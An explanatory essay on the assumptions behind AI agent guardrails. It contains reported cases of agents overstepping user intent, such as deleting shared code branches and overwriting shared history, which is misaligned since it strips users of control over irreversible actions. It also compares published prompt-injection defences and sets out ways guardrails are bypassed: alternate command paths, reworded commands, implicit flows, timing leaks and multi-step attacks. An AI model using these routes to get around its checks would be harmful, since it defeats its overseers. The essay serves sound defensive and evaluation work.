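# What AI agent guardrails assume about users and the world

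## What does a guardrail guarantee, and where do assumptions enter?

An AI agent is a language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists its parts as a model, the tools it can act with, and the instructions that define its behaviour. A tool call is the agent's request to run an outside operation, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a refund. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software runs the operation and adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next step. A trace is the ordered record of calls and results in one session.

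A guardrail is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or changes what the agent does. An instruction in the prompt is not a guardrail, because the model can fail to follow it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that could cancel a flight the customer had already taken, because the rule against it was only in the prompt. A guardrail acts on the tool call itself. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a support agent asks to cancel an order, and the software pauses the run until the application approves or rejects the request.

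A guardrail is either symbolic, which means it uses program code or logic, or learned, which means it relies on a trained model. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has both. Its users can write permission rules that forbid a tool or a pattern of commands. Anthropic notes that the program enforces these rules, not the model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a learned guardrail, in which a second language model judges the riskier tool calls before they run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A quick yes-or-no filter comes first, and only the calls it flags get a longer review.

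### Guarantees and low failure rates

Learned guardrails can be very good. An early version of Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, though it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a controlled study. A separate outside evaluation tested prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

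Anthropic still writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and the test results don't rule out successful attacks. Even if the 720 trials had been independent, zero successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%. They were not independent, because they consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The evaluators had also tuned the attacks against an older model, so the result doesn't show how well attacks tuned against the current model would work.

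A guarantee states that a property holds in every case, or with a stated probability, if certain assumptions hold. Hong and colleagues found that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of test runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. They argue that a company for which one leaked database is a disaster needs to know whether an action can be ruled out, and a better average doesn't show that. A few lines of code can rule out any refund above $50 that lacks an approval. They work the same way whichever model the agent uses and whatever text has hijacked it, because the code depends on neither. On three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues judged that symbolic methods could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that simple checks could enforce nearly all of those.

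But what the code rules out is a kind of call. The company wanted to rule out a kind of loss.

### Specifications and requirements

Software engineers have had terms for this gap since the 1990s. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes a requirement, which is what should be true in the world, from a specification, which is how the machine should behave where it interacts with the world. Its example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, where the requirement is that entries never exceed payments. Nobody can program this requirement directly, because the controlling software cannot detect entries. It receives signals only when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier halfway, and it can only lock or unlock the barrier.

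What closes the gap is a set of facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the software does. Each entry follows exactly one push. A locked barrier does not move. Hydraulic damping puts at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. Given those facts, it is enough to specify that the barrier stays locked until there is a coin in credit, and that once pushes have caught up with coins the software locks it again within 760 milliseconds. Entries can then never outnumber pushes, nor pushes coins. With S for the specification, E for the facts about the environment and R for the requirement, the pattern is

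E, S ⊢ R

which reads: from E and S together, one can prove R. S alone proves nothing about visitors. Suppose the damper leaks and two people can push through within half a second. The software still meets every line of its specification, and the zoo lets somebody in free. A programmer looking for the bug would not find one.

### The refund agent

The running example from here on is an online shop whose agent handles refunds by chat. The shop's rule is to refund only the verified account holder, never to refund more than the order's price, and to ask a person to approve anything above $50. (The last clause is close to one that Hong and colleagues give as typical of commercial software.) A symbolic guardrail for it fits in a few lines. For a refund of amount *a* on order *o*:

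```
allow refund(o, a) only if
    owner(o) = the account logged in to this session, and
    already_refunded(o) + a <= price(o), and
    (a <= 50, or an unused approval exists for this exact call)
```

That is S. The shop's R is about people and money: the money goes back to the customer who paid it, nobody gets back more than they paid, and a human has considered each large refund. To get from S to R, the shop assumes at least five things.

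- The login identifies the customer. The guardrail compares two account numbers, and a thief with the right password passes that comparison as easily as the owner does.
- The order record is correct. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe a parallel case for their own monitor, whose core they verified with the proof checker Lean: a compromised directory returns the wrong address, and the monitor correctly follows its rule and lets the message go there. If the shop's database lists a $40 order at $400, the refund check will be just as correct.
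- The refund tool pays once. One permitted call should move the stated amount one time. The awkward case is a call that fails after the money may already have left. Shivakumar and colleagues have their monitor use up the permission before the tool runs and never give it back, so a second attempt by the agent fails the check. In the shop, that would leave some customers waiting for money they are owed. It would do nothing about a payment tool that retries on its own.
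- The approver reads the request. Code can establish that an approval exists and that nobody has used it before. Whether the reviewer judged well is beyond it, as Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge for their system. In the controlled study behind auto mode, Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. They were coding in a test environment, not paying out a shop's money, so the figure does not transfer to refund clerks, but it does make "a person approved it" a much weaker fact than it sounds.
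- No other route to the money exists.

A guardrail also cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy. The shop's rule, as written, allows two $45 refunds on one $90 order without approval. If the shop wants to prevent that, it has to change the rule.

### Complete mediation

The last item on the list, that every action that matters passes through the check, is called complete mediation. The idea is old in computer security, where a check that a program can never avoid or tamper with is called a reference monitor. Every other property of the guardrail depends on complete mediation, because even a perfect check on one route can't stop money from leaving by another. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for carrying security information between an agent's controls, includes a test of this. The forbidden effect happened when a direct alternate path was open, even though every check on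 the normal path still worked correctly.

Agent products ordinarily include ways for an agent to act without passing through a given guardrail. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, developers can attach guardrails to function tools, which they define themselves, but according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the built-in tools for running shell commands and operating a computer do not go through the same checks. A guardrail on the user's opening message runs alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used a tool before the guardrail stops it. Anthropic similarly warns that a rule blocking commands that begin with "git push" does not match the same push written as "git -C . push", and that limiting the agent's web-reading tool to approved sites does not keep it off the network if it can still run a download program from the command line. If a shop's refund agent had a general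 command line and could read the payment provider's password, it could issue refunds without passing through a guardrail on its refund tool.

The paths a guardrail must cover are hard to count, even for people who set out to do it. *Governed MCP* (2026), which places checks on tool calls inside an operating system, first reported 123 paths, all of them mediated. After a recount on a rebuilt test harness found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated, the paper withdrew the first figure and narrowed its claim to two of the system's interfaces.

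The usual remedy is to remove the agent's other ways to act instead of guarding each one. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, hold that mediation is complete only if none remain. They propose running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, with no access to credentials and no network connection except, where needed, to the company that serves the model. *Kairos* (2026) puts the monitor at the edge of such a sandbox because monitors at the level of tool calls cover only the actions an agent declares. But a monitor at the edge can only approximate where data came from and cannot determine in advance what the user intended, so it will sometimes refuse legitimate work or let an attack out.

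Ciliberto and colleagues point out that isolating the agent is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep some direct access if nothing it could do through that access breaks the property. The shop's agent, for example, could safely read the public price list by any route. Isolating the agent also doesn't restrict anyone else. A clerk with a back-office refund button can issue refunds too, and "nobody gets back more than they paid" is false if the clerk refunds an order that the agent has already refunded.

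### From the model to the world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the general relation into one line. They surveyed cyber-physical systems, machines such as self-driving cars in which software controls physical parts, but nothing in the line is special to cars:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "then it follows that". The letters, with the refund agent filled in, are these:

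- *m* is a model in the engineer's sense, a simplified description of the system and not a language model. Here it is the check above, joined to an idealised refund tool that pays exactly what the call states.
- *x* stands for the materials used at design time, such as training data or test logs. A symbolic check may need almost none. For a learned guardrail, *x* includes the data that produced its error rate.
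- *Ĝ* is the abstract guarantee, a property of *m* and *x* alone: in the model, no sequence of calls refunds more than an order's price.
- *w* is the real system as the shop runs it, and *e* is the set of conditions it meets in use, including customers, outages at the payment provider and a tired approver.
- *G* is the operational guarantee, a claim about *w* and *e* that observation could prove false: no customer gets back more than they paid.
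- *u* is all four together, (w, e, m, x), and *A* is the assumption, a statement that is true or false of that combination.

If the property holds in the model, and the assumption about how the model matches the world also holds, then the property holds in the shop. A proof about *m* can establish the first condition but not the second. This is close to Jackson and Zave's pattern, except that their E covers only the environment, whereas *A* can also connect the design materials to the deployment. For example, a learned guardrail tested on last year's conversations needs the assumption that this year's are similar.

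When *A* is false, the rule supports no conclusion about *G*, which may still be true by luck. If the order record is wrong but the customer is honest, the shop loses nothing, though it no longer has a reason to expect that result. This is why Li and colleagues write that one should not trust a guarantee whose assumptions fail. Their account is slightly loose, because they define an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, while the formula treats *A* as a sufficient one. The two are consistent if "necessary" means that the argument for *G* fails without *A*. *G* itself might still hold under a weaker assumption, and an assumption stronger than *G* requires will sometimes cause a false alarm.

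### When an assumption is silent

Li and colleagues also require that an assumption be falsifiable and satisfiable, meaning that it is false in some possible situation and true in another. They excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because nobody could say what would violate them.

An assumption is silent when it could be false, the guarantee depends on it, and nobody wrote it down. The assumption that customers are polite could easily be false, but it isn't silent, because the refund guarantee doesn't depend on it. The assumption that the refund tool pays only once is silent, because it could be false, the guarantee depends on it, and the shop's rule doesn't mention it. The same kind of assumption is not silent for *Agenra*, because Shivakumar and colleagues list what the application must supply correctly, including tools that perform only their declared effects.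 Listing these conditions doesn't make them true, but it helps the person who installs the monitor know what to check.

An assumption counts as written down only if it appears where the person relying on the guarantee would find it. OpenAI documents that its built-in tools bypass the tool guardrails, so a developer who has read the page knows about the gap. A shop owner who has heard only that the guardrail checks every refund is as unaware of it as if nobody had documented it.

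## What do published guarantees say they depend on?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent (2025) and FORGE and APEX (2026) claim guarantees against prompt injection. None of these five designs relies on the agent's model to recognise an attack.

To compare them, suppose the refund agent now works for the shop's staff. A clerk tells it to read the return form for order 1042 and refund what the shop owes. The customer wrote the form, and it may contain text telling the agent to do something else with the money.

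### Keeping untrusted text away from the decision

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the agent's work between two models. One sees only the clerk's request and writes a plan to fetch the form, get the amount from it, and pay the refund. The other has no tools. It reads the form and returns the values the plan needs, each of which must be of a fixed type, such as an amount. Ordinary software runs the plan, tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

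*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) states that an injection in a design of this kind can corrupt an answer but cannot add a request. An injection in the form can't make the agent email the customer list. It can make the second model return 400 instead of 40, and the agent will then follow its plan and pay $400 unless the policy on tags forbids it.

CaMeL's designers argue that its design makes it secure, but they do not prove it, and Dongol's small formal model of its tags has a gap. Suppose the plan branches on the second model's answer and sends a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. Both numbers are public, so both calls pass the tag check, but the recipient learns something about whatever the answer depended on. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, because the information travels through the choice of branch rather than through a value. CaMeL has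 a strict mode meant to close this channel, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such side channels themselves and excluded attacks that do their harm through text alone, such as a misleading summary.

Planning before reading also makes agents complete fewer tasks and process more text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in banking, travel and office tasks, the CaMeL paper reports 77% of tasks solved under attack, against 84% with no defence. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival defence, found no successful attack on CaMeL in its standard tests, but measured a drop of about 20% in task success and about five times as much text processed.

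FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, gives every message and tool result two labels, one for trust and one for confidentiality, and passes the labels on to whatever the agent derives from them. It allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input. If the agent decides on a refund by reading the customer's form, FIDES blocks the refund call. This guarantee depends on the labels being correct. Narisetty and colleagues report that in FIDES's deployed form, unlabelled data counts as trusted. If the software that fetches return forms failed to label them, the check would treat the customer's text as trusted, just like the clerk's.

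### Checking calls against rules

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, applies the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. A language model turns the clerk's request into rules about tool names and arguments, such as a rule that the agent may refund order 1042 up to its price. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules. The model may revise the rules as tool results come in.

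Progent guarantees that no tool call falls outside the rules in force at that moment. But the model that revises those rules has read tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. The rules also don't cover how a call's arguments were produced. *APEX* raises this objection to several defences, including Progent, because text planted in an authorised source can influence the arguments of a permitted action while keeping them within the permitted values. For example, if order 1042 cost $400 and the shop owes a $40 refund, planted text could lead the agent to refund $400 without breaking the rules.

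FORGE does track where things come from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, have it keep a graph of every message, tool call and result, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE turns the graph into a list of facts and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language for databases. Datalog suits the job because it always reaches a definite answer on a finite list of facts. A policy for the shop, adapted from theirs, could read:

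```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Refund(a), Tainted(a), not Approved(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on untrusted input, directly or indirectly. The last rule blocks a refund that untrusted input may have influenced, unless somebody approved the refund.

FORGE guarantees that an action runs only if the policy permits it, given the recorded facts. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy faithfully represents the user's intent, and the guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. They trust the software that intercepts actions, tracks influence and applies the rules, and they exclude policies that would let the agent tamper with it. Whoever installs FORGE must make sure that it intercepts every action before the action takes effect, and that the facts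 it receives are true.

The recorded facts must also be complete, because Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If nobody records the return form as untrusted input, the rule does not treat the refund as tainted and lets it through without any warning. The same rule blocks a proper refund if nobody records the clerk's approval, but an omission like that soon produces a complaint.

### Compiling a contract from the request

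APEX has the most explicit theorem of the five. Someone first registers every tool, recording its inputs, outputs and whether it acts on the outside world. Then, before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the clerk's request into a fixed list of clauses, which the paper calls an authorization contract. For order 1042, the clauses might be to get the form, derive the amount due from it, and refund that amount on that order.

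When the agent proposes an outside action, APEX tries to reconstruct it from the contract and from its records of what each tool returned. An action *a* with arguments *v*₁, *v*₂, … passes only if the contract has a clause *c* such that

a = a_c and v_k ∈ J_{c,k} for every argument k

Here *a_c* is the action that the clause authorises, and *J_{c,k}* is the set of values the clause can justify for argument *k* from the results so far. A second mechanism plants random markers in places that no authorised value should come from, so a marker in an action shows that the action used an unauthorised value. APEX often can't place a marker without disturbing the task. Over 5,486 attack cases, it declined to place one in 32,043 of 38,518 decisions, leaving only the contract check.

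The theorem is that every outside action APEX lets through is one the request authorised. It has five conditions:

- The contract permits only what the request authorises.
- The records of tool calls are accurate.
- Where several values could satisfy a clause, the model picks the right one.
- Every outside action goes through the check.
- When APEX recovers from a rejected action, it keeps the contract and the history.

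The proof is short once these conditions are assumed. Meeting them is harder, and two of them depend on a language model, which has to write a correct contract and pick the right amount for "the amount due" when the form mentions both 40 and 400.

The choice of model makes some difference. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash running the defence, attacks succeeded in 0.56% of cases on one of six benchmarks and never on the other five. With GLM-5.2, the rate was 2.78% on that benchmark and 1.20% on one of the other five. Both rates are far below the 29% and 86% that *APEX* reports for the same benchmarks without a defence.

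For large catalogues, APEX's tool registry relies on the assumption that a tool acts on the outside world unless its name marks it as read-only. The paper presents this as the cautious choice, and it is when tool names are accurate. But a tool called "get_refund_status" that also issued a refund would escape the check.

### The premises side by side

| Defence | What it guarantees | Premises in the published accounts | What the deployer must still make true |
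|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan | The user's request is trustworthy; the attacker cannot alter the enforcing software; harm through text alone is out of scope | The policy on tags is right; any value taken from untrusted text is acceptable |
| FIDES | No consequential call whose decision rests on data labelled untrusted | The user's request is trustworthy; the attacker cannot alter the enforcing software | Every untrusted source carries a label |
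| Progent | No call outside the rules in force | A language model writes and revises the rules | The rules fit the task; attackers cannot talk the model into widening them |
| FORGE | No action that the policy forbids on the recorded facts | The policy matches the user's intent; the facts are true; FORGE intercepts every action in time; the monitor is intact | Somebody records every untrusted input |
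| APEX | No outside action that the request did not authorise | The request, registry and defence are trustworthy; the theorem's five conditions hold | Tools do what their names and registered interfaces indicate |

All five also need complete mediation, as does the *Proof-Carrying Contracts* design of Ciliberto and colleagues.

Nearly all published guarantees depend on trusting the user's request. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the user's prompt as generally trusted. This assumption fails when a user pastes in text that somebody else wrote, as real users do. The shop has a more basic problem, because the user in the original refund chat is the customer. A contract compiled from "refund me $400" would authorise exactly the payment that the shop wants to check. These designs protect the person making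 the request from third parties, but a shop also needs protection from that person, so it would have to keep its own refund rule as well.

A request can also let someone else decide what the agent does. He and colleagues exclude from scope what they call pure explicit delegation, such as a user asking the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker can then add an item to the list without needing an injection. They keep partial delegation in scope. If a web page's language decides whether Alice or Bob gets an email, an email to Carol still counts as an attack. The clerk's request is a borderline case, because the customer's form partly decides how much the shop owes. Wang and colleagues found that defences and benchmarks largely overlook tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads, which makes defences that block such material look more useful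 than they are. They built a benchmark of such tasks and tested eight defences on it, none of which was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

The protection also depends on which tools are in the list, because a plan written from a trusted request gives no protection if the planner picks a malicious tool. *APEX* reran CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded in 1.11% of cases against CaMeL and 0.64% against Progent. On a benchmark that lists the attacker's own tools beside the real ones, the rates were 13.77% and 14.26%, respectively. A competing team ran these tests with its own choice of model, and the benchmarks differ in other ways.

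### What the attacker can see and do

Whether an agent counts as secure also depends on the attacker one has in mind. Dongol studies agents that fix a plan before they read untrusted content, and compares each one with a reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. A pair of possible secrets leaks if the attacker, acting the same way in both cases, can tell the two apart from what comes out. The agent is relatively secure if, for all secrets s₁ and s₂,

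(s₁, s₂) leaks from the agent ⇒ (s₁, s₂) leaks from the reference agent

An agent is relatively secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing that the task would not have revealed anyway. Suppose an owner lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injection makes the assistant send the calendar, it is still relatively secure, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information.

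According to the main theorem, every plan is relatively secure under a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle, covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages, and a model that obeys injected text one call at a time, on a schedule fixed in advance. The guarantee therefore depends on what the attacker observes, how the attacker controls the model, and what an obeyed instruction can do. Changing any one of these can reverse the verdict on whether a plan is relatively secure.

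An example from Dongol shows that whether an agent is secure can depend on what an attacker can observe. Alice approves the exact text of a reply, which the monitor will let through once. An injection then makes the agent try to send a private value instead. The monitor blocks it unless the value is identical to the approved reply, in which case the message goes out one step early. The agent is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, because the same single reply appears either way. But it leaks information to an attacker who can also time the messages, because the timing reveals whether the private value equals the reply.

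The security of spotlighting depends on how much control an attacker has over the model. Spotlighting marks untrusted text and relies on the model not to follow instructions in it. The agent is secure if the model ignores those instructions, but if the attacker can choose how the model interprets marked text, the agent leaks data no matter how the text is marked. A proof cannot show which of these cases describes a real model.

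Finally, a guarantee depends on what an injected instruction can do if the agent obeys it. Withdrawing the agent's tools stops the instruction from calling them. But if the injected text works as a small program that can write to the agent's memory, it can put a secret in place of a value that the plan will send later. The secret then leaves in a call that the monitor correctly allows. Running the injected program in a sandbox that discards what it writes makes the agent secure again, at least against an attacker who cannot time its steps.

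Dongol also lists seven things that the deployment must establish:

- Trusted software runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change its steps.
- The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Untrusted content arrives only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- Refusals have no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
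- A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content.
- The attacker cannot write to trusted sources.

The last one is easy to get wrong, since a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source.

The theory covers leaks but excludes the shop's main worry, which is injections that make the agent act without revealing anything. An agent that paid a fraudulent refund could therefore still count as relatively secure. So could an agent that did nothing, because a monitor that refuses every call passes trivially.

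### Testing a guarantee by attack

Most attack rates that designers publish come from fixed benchmarks, whose attacks were written before the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that such benchmarks made an earlier generation of defences look stronger than they were. Those defences trained the model to resist injections or screened text for them. When Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to twelve of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against adaptive attacks. They work for LaunchSafe, whose own security tools, like Progent, rely on deterministic checks outside the model. Their paper calls this out-of-band defence.

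The study used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. It took the first eight AgentDojo user tasks in each of three settings (banking, the workplace chat service Slack, and office work) and paired each task with every attack goal for its setting. All experiments were run three times. The adaptive attack targeted the learned part of Progent, the model that revises the rules, by presenting the harmful step as a routine part of the job.

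On average, attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases with no defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive attack. The corresponding rates were 19.0%, 1.9% and 3.7% in banking, and 58.3%, 10.8% and 4.2% in Slack. No attack succeeded in the office tasks even without Progent, so those tasks provide no evidence about its effectiveness.

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which is odd. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording soft enough to get past the model that revises the rules was also too soft to sway the agent. If so, the low success rate partly reflects a weak attack. The test is therefore only mild evidence that the model is hard to fool. It is no evidence that the rules are adequate, because it did not include an attack that reaches its goal through calls the rules already allow.

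Under the standard attack, the defence also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about fifteen times as many model calls per task. The small model may be part of the reason. When *APEX* reran Progent on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, task success under attack was slightly higher with Progent (78%) than without it (74%).

### Requirements that code can enforce

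A correct policy has to exist before anyone can enforce it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 49 of them (61%) state no requirement. Another 19 (24%) give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Seven state rules that one could check against the agent's actions, and five were unclear.

One benchmark requires an agent to refuse to forge a passport but gives it no rule that safety comes before obeying the user. The expected answers don't always reveal the missing rule. In a benchmark for customer-relations agents, one task treats a question about a sales lead as a privacy violation, while another requires the agent to answer nearly the same question. All five benchmarks with rules that apply across tasks are for agents with a narrow job, where somebody can list the tools and rules in advance. Hong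 and colleagues caution that benchmarks show what researchers pay attention to. Companies may write better policies than these.

Their second study examined which requirements code can enforce for an airline service desk, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. The medical benchmark had no policy, so they had language models write one. Code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, which gives the overall 74% mentioned earlier. Only five needed more than a simple check, and all were medical rules about the order of calls or the flow of information.

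The requirements that code could not enforce were of four kinds:

- **Manner:** the medical assistant should stay neutral in tone.
- **Invention:** the agent should give no information that did not come from the user or a tool.
- **Procedure:** the agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense:** the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which leaves open what counts as asking.

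Some of these rules become enforceable if they are rewritten. The airline could block its compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that, but it is a different rule, and a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay" would get no compensation. Hong and colleagues treat the choice as an engineering trade-off between cost and remaining risk.

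In the third study, agents ran on the three benchmarks with and without the guardrails, and a language model played the user. No run with guardrails broke a requirement that code could have enforced. Without them, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one, and the highest figure came from medical tasks written to provoke violations.

Guarded agents completed no fewer tasks than unguarded ones. With GPT-5, success rose from 59% to 72% on the car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the medical records tasks. On the airline tasks, it rose from 68% to 70% with GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o, though neither airline difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can correct itself when it is given a reason for a refusal, whereas an unguarded agent would have finished with the wrong result.

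### What a perfect score presupposes

The guarded runs have zero violations by construction, because the same code blocks violations there and counts them in the unguarded runs. If a check implements its requirement incorrectly, neither count will reflect the error. The medical score also omits ten of the 34 enforceable requirements, because they needed expert knowledge that Hong and colleagues did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

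A perfect score also relies on the database being right, just as the shop's check relies on its order record. A benchmark cannot test this, because its flights exist only in the database and so cannot differ from their records. A real airline's records can be out of date, for example showing that a flight has not left when it has, and the score would not reveal this.

The user's identity is an even weaker point. In the airline benchmark, the tool for cancelling a ticket originally took only the ticket number. Hong and colleagues added a user number, which the guardrail compares with the ticket owner's. But the model supplies that number. If the agent is talking to one customer and enters another's number, by mistake or because an attacker persuaded it to, the check passes and the tool cancels the ticket. Hong and colleagues added parameters for the guardrails to six of the 16 airline tools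 and six of the eight medical tools. The shop's refund check avoids the identity problem because it takes the account from the login session, which the model cannot change.

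## Which assumptions about users fail?

Taking the account from the login session establishes which account a refund request came from, but not who typed it, whether the words are their own, whether they are honest, or whether the clerk who approves the payment has read the request. Designers seldom treat the user as a source of risk. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Six state no threat model, and none of the others includes the user as an adversary. They consider outside data, third-party tools, the agent's provider, or the agent itself when it errs or is manipulated by prompt injection.

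### The person behind the login

Every guardrail that checks who owns an account, including the shop's guardrail, will accept a thief who has the password. Controlled studies of agent permissions assign each participant a role, so they don't measure how often this failure occurs.

The shop could ask for a second proof of identity before a large refund, but this assumes that the thief doesn't also have the customer's phone. It would be better to let the refund tool pay only the card used for the order, so that any refund a thief requests goes to the customer. Nobody has to monitor this limit, but it assumes that the agent has no tool for changing the card on file, and it doesn't stop the agent from revealing the customer's home address in the chat.

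### Text in the user's place

CaMeL, FIDES and the other designs that trust the user's request are vulnerable when the user pastes in someone else's text because, as Narisetty and colleagues note, the labels are then wrong from the start. If a clerk pastes a customer's email under the words "deal with this", APEX could compile the customer's demands into the contract that is supposed to limit the agent.

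An agent's instruction can also be mistaken for the user's. When one agent hands part of a job to another, its instruction appears where the second agent expects the user's message, so the whole job looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs Claude Code's classifier when the first agent delegates, while the instruction is still recognisable as the agent's choice and not the user's.

Attacks through the user's message are also harder to stop than attacks through other text. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a language model to study the runs in which an agent's defences failed and then rewrite those defences. Against the improved defences, attacks succeeded in 15.4% of cases when the attacker controlled the user's message and 1.0% when the attacker controlled something the agent read during the task. Attacks through the agent's stored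 memory and its installed add-ons fell in between. These rates cover only attempted attacks, so they don't measure how often people paste in hostile text.

Labelling pasted text as untrusted assumes that the software can tell pasting from typing, and that the action doesn't need to depend on the pasted text. Often it does, as when the clerk wants the agent to make the payment requested in the email. Some designs then ask the user to approve the action. As Narisetty and colleagues observe, this lets the attacker target the user's judgement and brings back approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many.

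### Users who mean harm

The shop's refund rule doesn't rely on customers to be honest about an order's price or owner. But if the shop refunds customers who report that a parcel never arrived, a customer can lie and still get the money. The guardrail allows the refund because the account is verified, the order is real and the amount is below $50.

Dishonest users can also spread the harm over several requests. Ruan and colleagues tested this with an attacker that first plants something harmless-looking and triggers it later, choosing each request based on what the agent has done so far. A guardrail that judges one call at a time won't catch this, because no single call looks harmful. The two $45 refunds on one $90 order are a small example.

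Running totals are the natural remedy because they don't rely on trust or attention. If the shop allows each account at most *L* dollars of unreviewed refunds a month, a dishonest customer with *k* accounts can take at most *k* × *L*. The limit therefore assumes that *k* is limited too. If accounts are free to open, the shop has bounded the loss per account but not per person. Refunding only paid orders helps, because a customer must then buy something with each new account before getting a refund.

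### Requests that say too little

An honest user with a clear purpose may still not state it. In one incident logged by Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of some code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A tool-level permission doesn't help here, because the user asked the agent to delete branches. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions.

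A learned guardrail can try to judge whether the user's request covers the agent's action. Claude Code's classifier has instructions to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. When Anthropic examined cases of overreach that an early version had missed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history.

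Stricter reading also has a drawback, because people often welcome help they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond its task. When people had to approve every action, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 35% let it read their bank transactions. A guardrail could not predict that difference from the original request, however it interpreted the wording. The agent could ask the user, but then the guardrail depends on a permission prompt.

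### Simulated customers

Benchmarks make vague requests look rarer than they are. In many of them, a language model plays the user, following written instructions about what the user wants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested how realistically language models do this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. They had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks, with three people on each task, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role, using the same agent throughout.

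The models were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course when an agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people.

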